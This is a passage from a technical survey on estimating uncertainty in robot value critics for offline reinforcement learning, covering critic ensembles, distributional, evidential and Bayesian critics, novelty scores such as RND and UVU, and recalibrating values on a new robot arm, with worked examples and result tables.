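With independent targets, the lower bound is guaranteed to be below what the ensemble would predict without pessimism, but it can still be above the true value. If a new scene pushes the ensemble's mean 0.30 too high and the deviation is 0.02, the bound meets the theorem's standard for pessimism but is still far too high.

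The effect of choosing shared or independent targets depended on the benchmark task. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot must learn a route through a maze from recordings of other routes, with a reward only at the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that shared targets failed completely on AntMaze with both four and 64 critics, while independent targets, which required changing two lines of code, beat the best earlier results. On simpler running and hopping tasks, a shared minimum over four critics did as well as independent targets, but with 64 critics its performance dropped on seven of 12 datasets.

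An and colleagues had more success using the minimum of the critics' estimates as a shared target. On 18 running, hopping and walking datasets, their method averaged 84.5 on a scale where 100 is an expert policy, compared with 73.7 for a leading conservative loss. They adjusted the number of critics for each dataset, and some datasets needed hundreds. Shared targets can therefore train good policies, but this does not show that the critics' remaining disagreement is a usable measure of uncertainty.

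### Keeping the critics different

Critics can agree because the data determine the answer or because nothing in training made them differ. Osband and colleagues give the example of an environment without rewards, where every critic may learn to predict zero for all states, including those it has no data on. Similarly, if every robot demonstration succeeds, five critics trained to predict success probability can all output 1 in every state, including one where a cup is about to fall.

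Their remedy is a randomised prior function. Each critic is the sum of two networks:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a)

Each critic adds a trained network f_k to a prior p_k, a network whose random weights never change. Training adjusts only f_k, so that the sum fits the data. Suppose two critics have priors of 0.10 and −0.10 for a firm grasp whose value is 0.80. Training brings f_k to 0.70 for the first and 0.90 for the second, so both sums are 0.80. For an unfamiliar image, the priors might be −0.15 and 0.05. If the trained networks still output 0.70 and 0.90, the sums are 0.55 and 0.95. The critics disagree because f_k was not trained to compensate for the prior on that image. Osband and colleagues also vary the data, giving each recorded step a 50% chance of entering each critic's training set.

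An anchored ensemble applies a similar idea to the weights. Each critic draws its own random set of weights θ̃_k, the anchor, and training penalises distance from it:

Σ (y − f_θ(x))² + (σ_y²/λ)·‖θ − θ̃_k‖²

Here σ_y² is the variance of noise in the targets, and λ sets how far the weights may plausibly lie from the centre of the prior. For linear models with normally distributed noise, both methods give exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data, if matching noise is added to the training targets. This result does not extend to deep networks, where Osband and colleagues found that prior functions performed significantly better than anchoring. They suggest that a prior belief about one output value is easier to express than one about a huge number of weights. Anchoring also uses the random weights as both prior and starting point.

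An and colleagues keep critics apart in their response to actions. They noticed that large ensembles did badly when the critics' slopes pointed the same way. If all critics agree about a recorded action a, their disagreement a small distance k away, in direction w, is approximately:

Var[Q(s, a + k·w)] ≈ k² · wᵀ Var[∇_a Q(s, a)] w

If every critic gives a grasp the same value and has that value rising by 0.3 per centimetre as the gripper moves left, they also agree about a grasp one centimetre to the left, even if the data contain no such grasp. To reduce this agreement, a training penalty on the similarity of the slopes was added. On simulated hopping tasks, the penalty cut the number of critics needed from between 200 and 500 to fewer than 50. For a simulated hand that learns to turn a pen from only 25 human demonstrations, it raised the score from 9.5 to 52.1.

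A penalty that makes the critics respond differently to actions does not necessarily make their values differ when a new lamp or table appears in the scene. It also can't apply to a value function V that takes only images, because V has no action input.

### Uncertainty about several actions at once

Taking the minimum over the critics separately for each action can be too pessimistic. Suppose one critic gives the left grasp 0.9 and the right grasp 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The minimum is 0.5 for both grasps, which neither critic predicted. A policy that picks each grasp half the time would get a worst-case value of 0.5, although its average is 0.7 under both critics.

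*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) addresses this with Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which treats the values of all actions in a state as one vector and defines a set of plausible vectors. The policy's cautious value is the lowest average, weighted by its action probabilities, that any vector in the set gives. A box-shaped set gives the same result as taking the minimum across critics separately for each action. The convex hull, which contains only the critics' vectors and mixtures of them, gives 0.7 in the example.

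An ellipsoid around the mean vector μ, with covariance Σ and radius Υ, gives:

πᵀμ − Υ·√(πᵀΣπ)

Here π is the vector of probabilities with which the policy picks each action. The formula again subtracts a multiple of a deviation from a mean, but the deviation is now calculated for the whole policy and accounts for critics whose errors offset each other.

The advantage of ellipsoids over the minimum was largest when data were scarce. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the minimum scored 69 and an ellipsoid scored 97 with 1,000 recorded steps. With 100,000 steps, they scored 98 and 104. Ellipsoids that covered 90% of the critics' vectors did better than those that covered all of them, probably because the smaller ones left out extreme critics.

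These tests used small decision problems, two simple control tasks and Atari games, all with a fixed list of actions. A robot could apply the same calculation to a short list of candidate movements, but Chenreddy and Delage did not test it on a robot. They also warn that the sampled value vectors all train towards the same target, so the set can shrink to a single point without a prior, early stopping or another safeguard. A small set therefore does not prove that the data determine the values.

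### Ensembles on real robots

An early use on a real arm shows the method helping in some new scenes and failing in another. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, trained a world model on recordings from an xArm, with five Q-functions on top of one learned image encoder. The planner imagined many action sequences and scored each one as:

γ^h·(Q(z_h, a_h) − λ·u_h) + Σ_(t<h) γ^t·(R(z_t, a_t) − λ·u_t)

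Here z_t is the predicted state in the encoder's features, R the predicted reward and u_t the standard deviation of the five Q-values. The penalty applies at each imagined step, so the planner avoids sequences that pass through or end in uncertain states. The penalty needs no retraining, and an engineer can change λ at any time.

The researchers then continued training in altered scenes. In a picking task with unfamiliar objects on the table, success rose from 22% to 67% after 20 trials on the robot. When they changed the colour of the object, success was 0% both before and after 20 trials. A penalty on uncertain actions doesn't help if the robot never reaches a reward to learn from. Each figure is an average over 18 trials and measures the whole system, including the retraining, so it can't show how well the critics' spread matched the error in their values.

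*OVOGO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving VLAs from recorded experience, uses disagreement to decide which changes to make to a policy. Its critic has five members, each with two Q outputs, and all ten outputs use the same frozen image and language encoders. Each member has its own training target, which combines the observed reward over a series of actions with a cautious estimate of the later value, taken from a learned distribution. Each member's two outputs share its target, so the ten outputs are trained as five separate pairs.

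At each recorded observation, the current policy proposes eight action sequences. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each of the ten outputs, subtract its average over the eight candidates.
2. Keep a candidate's score only if all ten results have the same sign.
3. Use the result closest to zero as the candidate's advantage.

If the critics' outputs for a candidate are between 0.03 and 0.08 above their averages, its advantage is 0.03. If nine outputs are above and one is below, its advantage is zero and it has no influence on the policy.

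The subtraction cancels any error that all eight candidates share, so OVOGO depends mainly on their order and the gaps between them.

Agreement is useful only if the outputs differ between actions. The critic therefore also trains on comparisons, in which it should score an action from a successful attempt above distorted versions of that action. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the original policy succeeded in 60.7% of attempts. Training with a critic that lacked these comparisons raised the success rate to 61.0%, and training with the full critic raised it to 68.2%. Training with a critic that learned only from comparisons, not returns, lowered it to 55.9%.

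On a real UR5e arm with a multi-fingered hand, the policy stacked blocks in 9 of 20 attempts before training and 16 of 20 after. The critic had trained on 100 attempts by that policy on the same task. These results support the method in its source setting, but the experiment did not test it on a different robot.

### When all members read the same features

A shared frozen encoder limits how much the critics' outputs can differ for the same image. Suppose a laboratory builds five critics on one such encoder and moves them to a new arm and table. For a firm grasp they output 0.81, 0.79, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.77. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.02, which suggests near certainty. The arm then succeeds in eight of 40 attempts from such grasps, a rate of 0.20. The mean is therefore too high by 0.60, or 30 standard deviations.

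Chance in the trials can't explain the gap. The 95% Wilson interval for eight successes in 40 trials is 0.10 to 0.35, and even if the true success rate were 0.35, the error would exceed 22 standard deviations of the critics' estimates. Pessimistic estimates don't close the gap either. The minimum across the critics is 0.77, and the lower bound is 0.72 with β = 4 and 0.64 with β = 8, the two settings that Ghasemipour and colleagues used in their maze tests.

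The five critics may agree on a wrong value because the new lighting makes their shared encoder give a loose grasp the features of a firm one. All five learned from the same data that those features are worth about 0.80. The error may also come from a weak grip that doesn't show in the image, in which case even giving each critic its own encoder would not reveal it.

Disagreement between critics measures how well the training data determine an input's value in the source setting. It does not measure whether that value still applies after the scene or body changes. Critics trained on one arm can agree closely on a new arm because the old arm's data determine their estimates well, even if those estimates are wrong for the new arm.

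A short calculation shows how shared errors hide from the spread. Suppose each critic's error has mean zero and variance s² over many situations, and the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ. Then:

average squared error of the mean = s²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

average squared deviation between critics = s²·(1 − ρ)·(K − 1)/K

The table takes the square roots for critics whose individual errors are typically 0.30.

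| Correlation between errors | Spread of 5 critics | Error of their mean | Error of the mean of 64 critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the critics' errors are independent, the spread of their estimates overstates the error of their mean. With five critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.99, the spread understates that error by a factor of 11, and increasing the number of critics to 64 barely helps. A visual shift can sharply raise the correlation because it disturbs every critic's input in the same way.

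Critics that share an encoder can still disagree more after a shift. If the new image produces features unlike any in training, the critics may extrapolate from them differently. Prior functions should help in that case. But a prior function that takes the encoder's output as input can't distinguish two images to which the encoder gives the same features. To do so, it would need to process the image without the shared encoder.

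Evidence from simulation also suggests that an ensemble is weaker when its critics share most of their network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested critics that share all layers except the last, along with two other designs that save computation by sharing weights. All three designs did reasonably well on the simpler tasks but failed with most settings in the mazes, where fully separate networks succeeded. The shared layers were trainable and the inputs were not camera images, so the result is only indirect evidence about critics that share a frozen image encoder.

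Most of these experiments evaluate an ensemble by the performance of the resulting policy, which does not show whether the spread of the critics' value estimates follows the error in those estimates. A laboratory can check this with the rollouts it collects for a reliability diagram by sorting the states by spread, dividing them into two or three groups, and comparing the average value with the average return in each group. If the error is as large in the group with the smallest spread as in the others, the spread does not indicate which values to trust on that robot.

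The laboratory can also check the critics without attempting the task, by photographing the same grasp under the old and new lighting and running all the critics on both pictures. If their mean moves from 0.80 to 0.65 while their deviation stays at 0.02, the new lighting has caused an error that the deviation doesn't reflect. This check measures only how the picture affects the critics' estimates, so it can't rule out a change in the true value.

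### How many critics to train

The number of critics matters most on tasks that require combining parts of different recordings. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed no change between four and 64 critics on running and hopping tasks. On the two largest mazes, scores rose from 46.8 to 72.6 and from 58.2 to 71.4. Four critics already did well on the smaller mazes, but the results depended more on other settings.

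A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of spread. With K independent critics and normally distributed values, the typical relative error in the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(K − 1)), or 35% for five critics, 24% for ten and 9% for 64. With five critics, a change in spread from 0.02 to 0.03 at a single state is therefore weak evidence, though an average over many states is more stable.

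The extra training time and memory depend on how much of the network the critics share. In tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, four separate critics took about 1.6 times as long to train as one, and 64 took about nine times as long. Sharing all but the last layer reduced the extra time for 64 critics to about 14%. An and colleagues used small networks, and even 500 critics only doubled the training time of the standard two-critic method because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. However, memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes. With the slope penalty, the smaller ensemble took 1.4 times as long as the standard method and used 1.8 gigabytes.

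On robots that use cameras, the encoder takes most of the compute. The trainable part of OVOGO's critic has about 7.8 million parameters, while its language encoder alone has 270 million. Adding outputs to a shared encoder therefore takes far less compute than adding encoders. For a move to a new scene, a laboratory that can run only a few critics would probably learn more from two or three with different encoders than from 50 outputs on the same one. Encoders trained on similar images can still make the same errors, so their agreement also needs checking against trials on the new robot.

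## Uncertainty from a single critic

Running several image encoders takes a lot of computing power, so many methods estimate uncertainty from one critic. The critic can predict a whole distribution of returns, output a measure of the evidence for its prediction, or treat some of its weights as uncertain. A separate network can also score how much a new image differs from the training images.

Most of these estimates depend only on the current frame. Like the value itself, they may change when a new lamp is added to the scene, but not when the robot's body changes in a way that the images don't yet show.

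### A distribution of returns

A distributional critic gives a probability to each of many possible returns. The critic that Yu and colleagues built for *Value as Memory* uses 256 evenly spaced returns between 0 and 1, known as atoms. If atom k stands for the return z_k and has the probability p_k, then:

V = Σ_k p_k·z_k

spread² = Σ_k p_k·(z_k − V)²

Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ_k q_k·log p_k, between the predicted probabilities p and a target distribution q. In TD training, the target starts from the distribution the network predicts H steps later and moves each atom from z_k to R + γ^H·z_k. If no reward arrives in between and γ^H is 0.9, the probability at a return of 1 moves to a return of 0.9. That return lies halfway between two atoms, so each receives half of the probability.

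The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each target occurs for that input. The spread of these probabilities therefore describes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from random rewards, random transitions and the policy's random choices, as *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) points out. More data make the estimate of this spread more accurate but do not shrink the spread to zero.

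When γ is 1 and the only reward is a 1 for success, the standard deviation of the return adds no information beyond the value V. Every return is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is √(V(1 − V)). If a new lamp makes the encoder give a loose grasp the features of a cup that is almost on the shelf, the critic would probably predict a value near 1 and a standard deviation near 0, even though the grasp may fail.

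| View | Probability of return 0 | Probability of return 1 | Value | Spread | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm grasp, old lamp | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Loose grasp, new lamp | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The spread is narrower for the value that is badly wrong. The wide spread for the firm grasp is correct, because the task fails one time in five.

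The spread is more informative when successful attempts differ in length. With a discount of 0.99, an arm that always succeeds after 69 steps has a value of 0.50, and so does an arm that succeeds immediately half the time and fails otherwise. The spread is 0 for the first arm and 0.50 for the second.

The spread of a critic's predicted distribution also depends on how engineers label the data. When Yu and colleagues train their critic on t/T, they blur each label with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 0.006. A critic that fits these labels exactly has a spread of about 0.006 on every frame, even just before a risky insertion. In later training, they mix a target of zero with the real outcome for states before a human takeover, which widens the spread. If the two count equally and 80% of the complete attempts succeed, the predicted distribution has peaks at 0 and 1 and a mean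 of 0.40.

In this system, the policy also receives a short history of the critic's recent mean values. Replacing the final critic with one saved early in TD training lowered the success rate from 97% to 85% at assembling a box, from 89% to 69% at folding laundry, and from 77% to 50% at building a magnetic toy bus. The experiment used the same robot throughout and did not test whether the spread would have shown that the critic was out of date.

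Other distributional critics predict quantiles, such as the return that 10% of attempts fall below. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) treats this distribution as aleatoric uncertainty. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that the predicted quantiles can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which also changes their variance. A wide spread in a new scene could therefore come from a risky task or an unfamiliar image.

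Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires more than one quantile critic. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) computes the epistemic part as the variance of each quantile across several critics, averaged over the quantiles. It computes the aleatoric part by averaging each quantile across the critics, then taking the variance of those averages. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and two critics with ten quantiles each predict a 90% and a 50% chance of success. Their quantiles differ at four of the ten positions, which gives an epistemic variance of 0.10 and an aleatoric variance of 0.11. These sum to 0.21, the variance of an outcome with a 70% chance of success.

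### A critic that outputs its own evidence

An evidential critic estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass, without the cost of several networks that *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for ensembles. It treats the return from a state as normally distributed, with an unknown mean μ and variance σ². The network outputs four numbers, ω, ν, α and β, that describe which means and variances are plausible:

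σ² ~ InverseGamma(α, β)

μ ~ Normal(ω, σ²/ν)

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply this to a value function. The value is ω, and the two kinds of uncertainty are:

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance = β/(ν·(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν. The variance of an average falls with the number of observations in the same way, so ν acts as a count of the evidence. For a firm grasp with ω = 0.80, ν = 10, α = 3 and β = 0.3, the aleatoric variance is 0.15 and the epistemic variance is 0.015, or standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.12.

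However, observed returns alone can't determine this split. Training fits a Student-t distribution to the returns, and this distribution depends on ω, α and β·(1 + 1/ν), but not on β and ν separately. With ω = 0.80 and α = 3, both rows below fit any set of returns equally well.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

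Akgül and colleagues expected the basic method to make training unstable, so they add hyperpriors, which favour some values of the four outputs over others. The hyperpriors also influence how the uncertainty is split, so the reported epistemic uncertainty partly reflects a choice made before training. The loss covers only training images, so nothing forces ν to fall when the lamp changes.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes posterior networks, an evidential design that avoids the arbitrary estimates ordinary networks can give for extreme inputs. A grasp under a new lamp may not be an extreme input, particularly if the encoder maps it to features similar to those seen in training.

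Akgül and colleagues tested their critic on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose dynamics changed during training. In one set of tests, the floor's friction moved through 15 levels between 0.5 and 4.0. In the other, selected joints lost torque in steps of 25% until they were paralysed, then regained it. The table gives the average return over all of training. PPO is a standard training algorithm, and PFO is a version of it designed for changing conditions.

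| Method | Changing friction | Weakening joints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 2406 | 2133 |
| PFO | 2279 | 2184 |
| PPO with evidential critic | 2658 | 2643 |
| PPO with evidential critic and exploration bonus | 2962 | 2781 |

The bonus adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each action's advantage, which encourages the robot to try uncertain actions. A second way of computing the bonus gave similar results (2908 and 2828). Most of the gain in the joint tests came without any bonus, so the evidential critic helped even when the policy did not use the critic's uncertainty to explore. The total time for all runs rose by about 1%, from 74.8 to 75.6 hours.

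The critic and policy in these results adapted faster, and both kept training on the changed robot. Akgül and colleagues argue that the critic's uncertainty rises when the dynamics change and that this keeps the critic learning, but they did not test whether the uncertainty was calibrated. A laboratory that freezes its critic and moves it to a new arm cannot rely on that continued training.

### Dropout

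Dropout trains a network while randomly switching off some of its units. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same image through the network many times, and takes the variance of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. If dropout applies only to the last layer's inputs, the variance is:

Var = p/(1 − p) · Σ_i (w_i·h_i)²

Here p is the probability of switching off a unit, h_i is the unit's output and w_i is its weight. If p is 0.1 and 100 units each contribute 0.008 to a value of 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.027. Increasing the training data from ten firm grasps to 10,000 changes the standard deviation only if it changes the weights or the units' outputs.

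*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested this method and a variant that adjusts the dropout rate during training. Even with the variant, uncertainty did not decrease as training went on and was not reliably higher for unfamiliar states. The tests covered few environments, and the paper leaves open whether the failure is general.

### A Bayesian last layer

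A Bayesian last layer keeps the encoder fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. The value is wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) stands for the features of image x. If the weights have a normal prior with variance τ² and the returns have noise variance σ², the epistemic variance is:

φ(x)ᵀ · [Σ_i φ(x_i)·φ(x_i)ᵀ/σ² + I/τ²]⁻¹ · φ(x)

This estimate does shrink with data. Suppose 100 firm grasps share the same feature vector of length 1, σ is 0.4, and τ is 1. The standard deviation for another firm grasp is about 0.4/√100 = 0.04. For an image whose features are at right angles to all the training features, the standard deviation stays at 1. But if the new lamp gives a loose grasp the same features as a firm one, the standard deviation for the loose grasp is also about 0.04.

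As in a calibration test, the calculation should count rollouts, not frames. Counting 50 frames from each of the 100 grasps would lower the standard deviation to 0.006 without adding evidence about success.

A fixed set of features can also make the uncertainty estimate too small in unfamiliar regions. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem, called variance starvation, for Bayesian regression on random features. The model can represent only functions built from its features, so data in one region can appear to determine the value in another. A last layer built on a trained encoder also uses a fixed set of features, so it could have the same problem.

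Deep kernel learning replaces the linear last layer with a Gaussian process, which bases its uncertainty on similarity to training examples. According to *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, this method does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Scores for new inputs

With plenty of data, the variance of a Bayesian last layer is approximately (σ²/n)·φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x), where M is the average of φ(x_i)·φ(x_i)ᵀ over the n training images. The second factor, φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x), measures how unusual the features are and can be computed without returns. Distance scores either use this kind of measure directly or take the distance to the nearest training image in feature space.

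Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty with two networks. One, g, keeps its random starting weights. The other, u, learns to reproduce g's output on the training images. The score for a new image is:

½·(u(x) − g(x))²

The error in random network distillation is small on images like those in training and usually larger elsewhere. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that for infinitely wide networks the expected error equals the variance of an ensemble trained by ordinary regression. That variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so two robots with identical training images but opposite outcomes would have the same expected error.

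A novelty score has no fixed relation to the size of the critic's error. A blue tablecloth might raise the score fivefold while the critic's value stays within 0.02 of the truth, and a weak gripper might leave the score normal while the value is 0.30 too high. An engineer can set an alarm threshold on the score but can't correct the value by subtracting the score from it.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured the difference between detecting new inputs and predicting errors. They used ten randomised prior functions, like those added to ensembles. The uncertainty estimate was whatever part of these functions training had not cancelled. On eight standard regression datasets, they hid the middle third of one input's range from training. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty separated familiar points from hidden points with unusually large errors, and the correlation shows whether uncertainty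 rose with the size of the error.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random functions from ordinary networks | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Rapidly varying random functions | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The rapidly varying functions were best at detection but no better than the ordinary ones at indicating the size of the error. The ensemble had the highest correlation with error size, but it was still weak at 0.304. The true functions behind these datasets are unknown, so the researchers measured errors against another network trained on all the data.

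A novelty score could detect some hidden changes in a robot if its input included motion. A laboratory could train RND on each frame together with the command that followed and the next frame. If the new arm moves twice as far for the same command, the combination is unfamiliar even when both frames look normal. This method should reveal a change in gain or delay, but not a weak grip.

### Carrying uncertainty back from later states

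An RND score for the current frame doesn't measure how novel later frames will be. A firm grasp can score as familiar even if the policy is about to move the cup to a part of the shelf that is missing from the data. The uncertainty of a value estimate should also reflect gaps in the data for these later states.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, calculate this with a recursion similar to the Bellman equation. They start from a range of plausible models of the robot's dynamics, and p̄ is the average of those models. The epistemic variance U of a value then satisfies:

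U(s) = γ²·u(s) + γ²·Σ_(a,s′) π(a | s)·p̄(s′ | s, a)·U(s′)

The local term u(s) is the uncertainty that the next step adds:

u(s) = Var_p̄[V̄(s′)] − E_p[Var_p(V_p(s′))]

Here V̄ is the average value over the plausible models, and V_p is the value under one model p. The variance under the averaged model comes from both chance and lack of knowledge. Subtracting the average of the variances within each model removes the part due to chance.

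In the cup example, suppose a firm grasp gets the cup above the shelf with an estimated probability of 0.625. The value from there is estimated at 0.80, and both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10. A dropped cup is worth 0. With γ = 1, the local term is 0.1500 − 0.1458, or 0.0042, and the later state contributes 0.625 × 0.01, or 0.0063. The total variance is 0.0104, so the value of 0.50 for a firm grasp has a standard deviation of about 0.10. An earlier version of the recursion, which gives only an upper limit, yields 0.11.

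The result is exact only if what is learned from the data about one state and action is independent of what is learned about every other, and the robot never visits the same state twice in an attempt. Changing the gripper violates the independence assumption because grip strength affects every stage. If the two uncertainties in the example rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be about 0.14.

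A robot that drops the cup and tries again revisits states. Adding the time step to the state formally removes these repeats, but the same unknown probability then appears at several time steps, so independence no longer holds exactly. Even when no state repeats and independence holds, the models, like the critics in an ensemble, reflect the old robot's data, so the variance can stay near zero on a new arm until new rollouts change the models.

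Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, carry uncertainty back without a model of the dynamics. Their method, UVU, gives RND's second network an artificial reward computed from the fixed random network:

r_g = g(s, a) − γ·g(s′, a′)

The fixed network g is the value function for this reward. The second network learns from the reward by TD and can recover g only if the data cover what the policy will do later. Its remaining error therefore also reflects missing data later in the task. For infinitely wide networks, this error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions.

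The UVU paper compares the method with others in a simulated grid with four coloured doors. The recorded data came from an agent that acted expertly except in certain situations, such as when the target door was on the north wall. Each trained agent could reject some door colours as tasks before being assigned one of the rest. A good uncertainty estimate should lead it to reject the tasks it would fail.

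| Method | Average return, smallest grid | Average return, largest grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Plain RND did worse than random rejection on all six grid sizes. Most combinations of task and grid already appeared in the data. The difficulty was that the learned policy would later depart from the recorded actions, which is a change of policy. The test did not alter the images or the dynamics.

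Diaz-Bone and colleagues identify another problem with passing uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. If a TD-trained critic includes a fixed random function g, its trainable part learns from the reward r + γ·g(s′, a′) − g(s, a), and the terms in g act as noise. They therefore use separate networks to learn the value from the real reward, cancel g on visited states, and pass the remaining uncertainty back.

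They tested this with a frozen policy on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run. They estimated the true value of each test state from 16 rollouts. On the pole task, separate training was better at detecting rarely visited states, and its uncertainty followed the value error more closely. On the running task, this held only when the random functions varied slowly enough. Some predicted values in rarely visited states were still badly wrong, and the true value was sometimes more than one predicted standard deviation from the prediction. The critics received joint positions and speeds instead of images, so the effect of a new background remains untested.

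The table lists the expected reactions of a frozen critic that reads images, inferred from the formulas. The experiments by Diaz-Bone, Zanger, Akgül and their colleagues did not test such a critic in a new scene or on a new body.

| Method | Extra cost | Reaction to a new background | Reaction to a new body with a familiar image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return distribution | A wider output layer | Unpredictable; the spread may narrow or widen | None; the spread still describes chance on the old body |
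| Evidential critic | Four outputs; about 1% more time in Akgül and colleagues' tests | Unpredictable; ν may stay high | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many passes per image | Unreliable | None |
| Bayesian last layer | One matrix and one pass | Rises if the encoder produces unfamiliar features | None |
| Distance score or RND | Stored features or two more networks | Often rises, even if the value is still correct | None from a single frame; may rise if the input includes commands and their results |
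| Variance recursion | A range of learned dynamics models | Rises if the models treat the scene as unfamiliar | None until new rollouts change the models |
| UVU | Two more networks, one trained by TD | Often rises, even if the value is still correct | None |

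## Correcting values and setting stopping thresholds with a few new trials

These uncertainty estimates don't correct wrong values. A laboratory needs outcomes from the new arm to do that. A few dozen attempts can show what success rate an old value of 0.80 corresponds to on the new arm. The laboratory can also use them to set a threshold at which the robot stops or asks for help, which can work even if nobody corrects the values.

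### Maps from old values to new ones

A recalibration map g takes the critic's output V and returns a corrected value, g(V). The critic does not change, unlike the models in RoboValue that received a demonstration. To fit the map, an engineer needs the critic's values for states on the new arm, each paired with the return that followed.

A linear map, g(v) = a + b·v, has only two numbers to estimate, so it suits the smallest data sets. In the cup example, the line −0.52 + 1.34·v turns the critic's four values into 0.09, 0.29, 0.56 and 0.76, all within 0.06 of the true success rates. A line is less reliable outside the range of the data. This one would turn a value of 0.30 into −0.11, which an engineer would have to raise to zero.

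A histogram map sorts the values into bins and returns the average outcome in each bin. It can follow a curve of any shape, but every bin needs its own data. van der Laan and Kallus suggest that the number of bins should grow roughly with the cube root of the number of data points, which means about five bins for 100 points and ten for 1,000. On a robot, it is safer to count whole rollouts as data points than to count frames.

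Suppose the new arm makes only ten attempts from each situation, which gives a success rate for each one. An isotonic map is the best-fitting curve through these rates that never goes down as the critic's value rises. The fitting procedure goes through the rates in order of the critic's value and merges neighbours wherever a rate is lower than the one before it.

| Situation | Critic's value | Successes in 10 attempts | Isotonic map | True success rate |
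| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper beside the cup | 0.45 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loose grasp | 0.60 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Firm grasp | 0.80 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Cup above the shelf | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

By chance, loose grasps succeeded more often than firm ones, so the map pools them into 9 successes in 20 attempts. This removes a difference that the critic had captured correctly. A line fitted to the same four rates gives 0.34 for loose grasps and 0.56 for firm ones, which is closer to the truth.

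With more data, the isotonic map is the better choice when the old values still rank states correctly but their relation to the true values is curved. This happens when an arm works at half speed, because each true discounted value is then the square of the old one. A line fitted to states from which the old arm needed 10, 50 and 100 steps to succeed stays within about 0.05 of the true values there. For a state 200 steps away, the line gives −0.19, although the true value is 0.02.

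van der Laan and Kallus compared the maps in small artificial decision problems. When the distortion was linear, the linear map cut the squared error of the values by 25% and the isotonic map by 27%. When the distortion was curved, the linear map cut it by only 3%, while the isotonic and histogram maps each cut it by about 8%.

### Why a map cannot restore a wrong order

If V(s₁) is lower than V(s₂), a non-decreasing map g gives g(V(s₁)) ≤ g(V(s₂)). It can make the two values equal, but it can't reverse their order.

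In Han and Niranjani's simulations, π0 succeeded on 77% of object tasks and 45% of layout tasks with the delayed Panda, but on 42% and 61% with the weak-wristed KUKA. Suppose a critic learned the Panda's rates and a laboratory then fits an isotonic map on the KUKA, using equal numbers of both kinds of task. The success rate on the KUKA falls as the critic's value rises. An isotonic map can't decrease, so it returns the average, 0.515, for both kinds. The result is calibrated, but it no longer helps in choosing between them.

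A histogram map could change 0.77 to 0.42 and 0.45 to 0.61, which would restore the order of the two groups. This works only if every state with a value of 0.77 comes from an object task. If the critic also assigns 0.77 to a state from an easy layout, both states receive the same corrected value, because the map's only input is the critic's value.

van der Laan and Kallus express this limit as a bound on the error of a value function:

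error of V ≤ √C/(1 − γ) · (calibration error + refinement error)

The refinement error is the error that remains after applying the best possible map to V, and C measures how far the robot drifts from the states in the data. Recalibration reduces only the calibration error. The bound shows where error comes from but gives little information about its size, because the factor in front is at least 100 when γ = 0.99.

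Recalibrating Q with a strictly increasing map also has no effect on a robot that picks the candidate action with the highest Q, because the ranking stays the same. It does change the gaps between values, and therefore the advantages used in training.

### Bellman calibration

Fitting a map to returns requires attempts that run to the end. van der Laan and Kallus use single steps instead. They call a value function Bellman calibrated if, for every value v:

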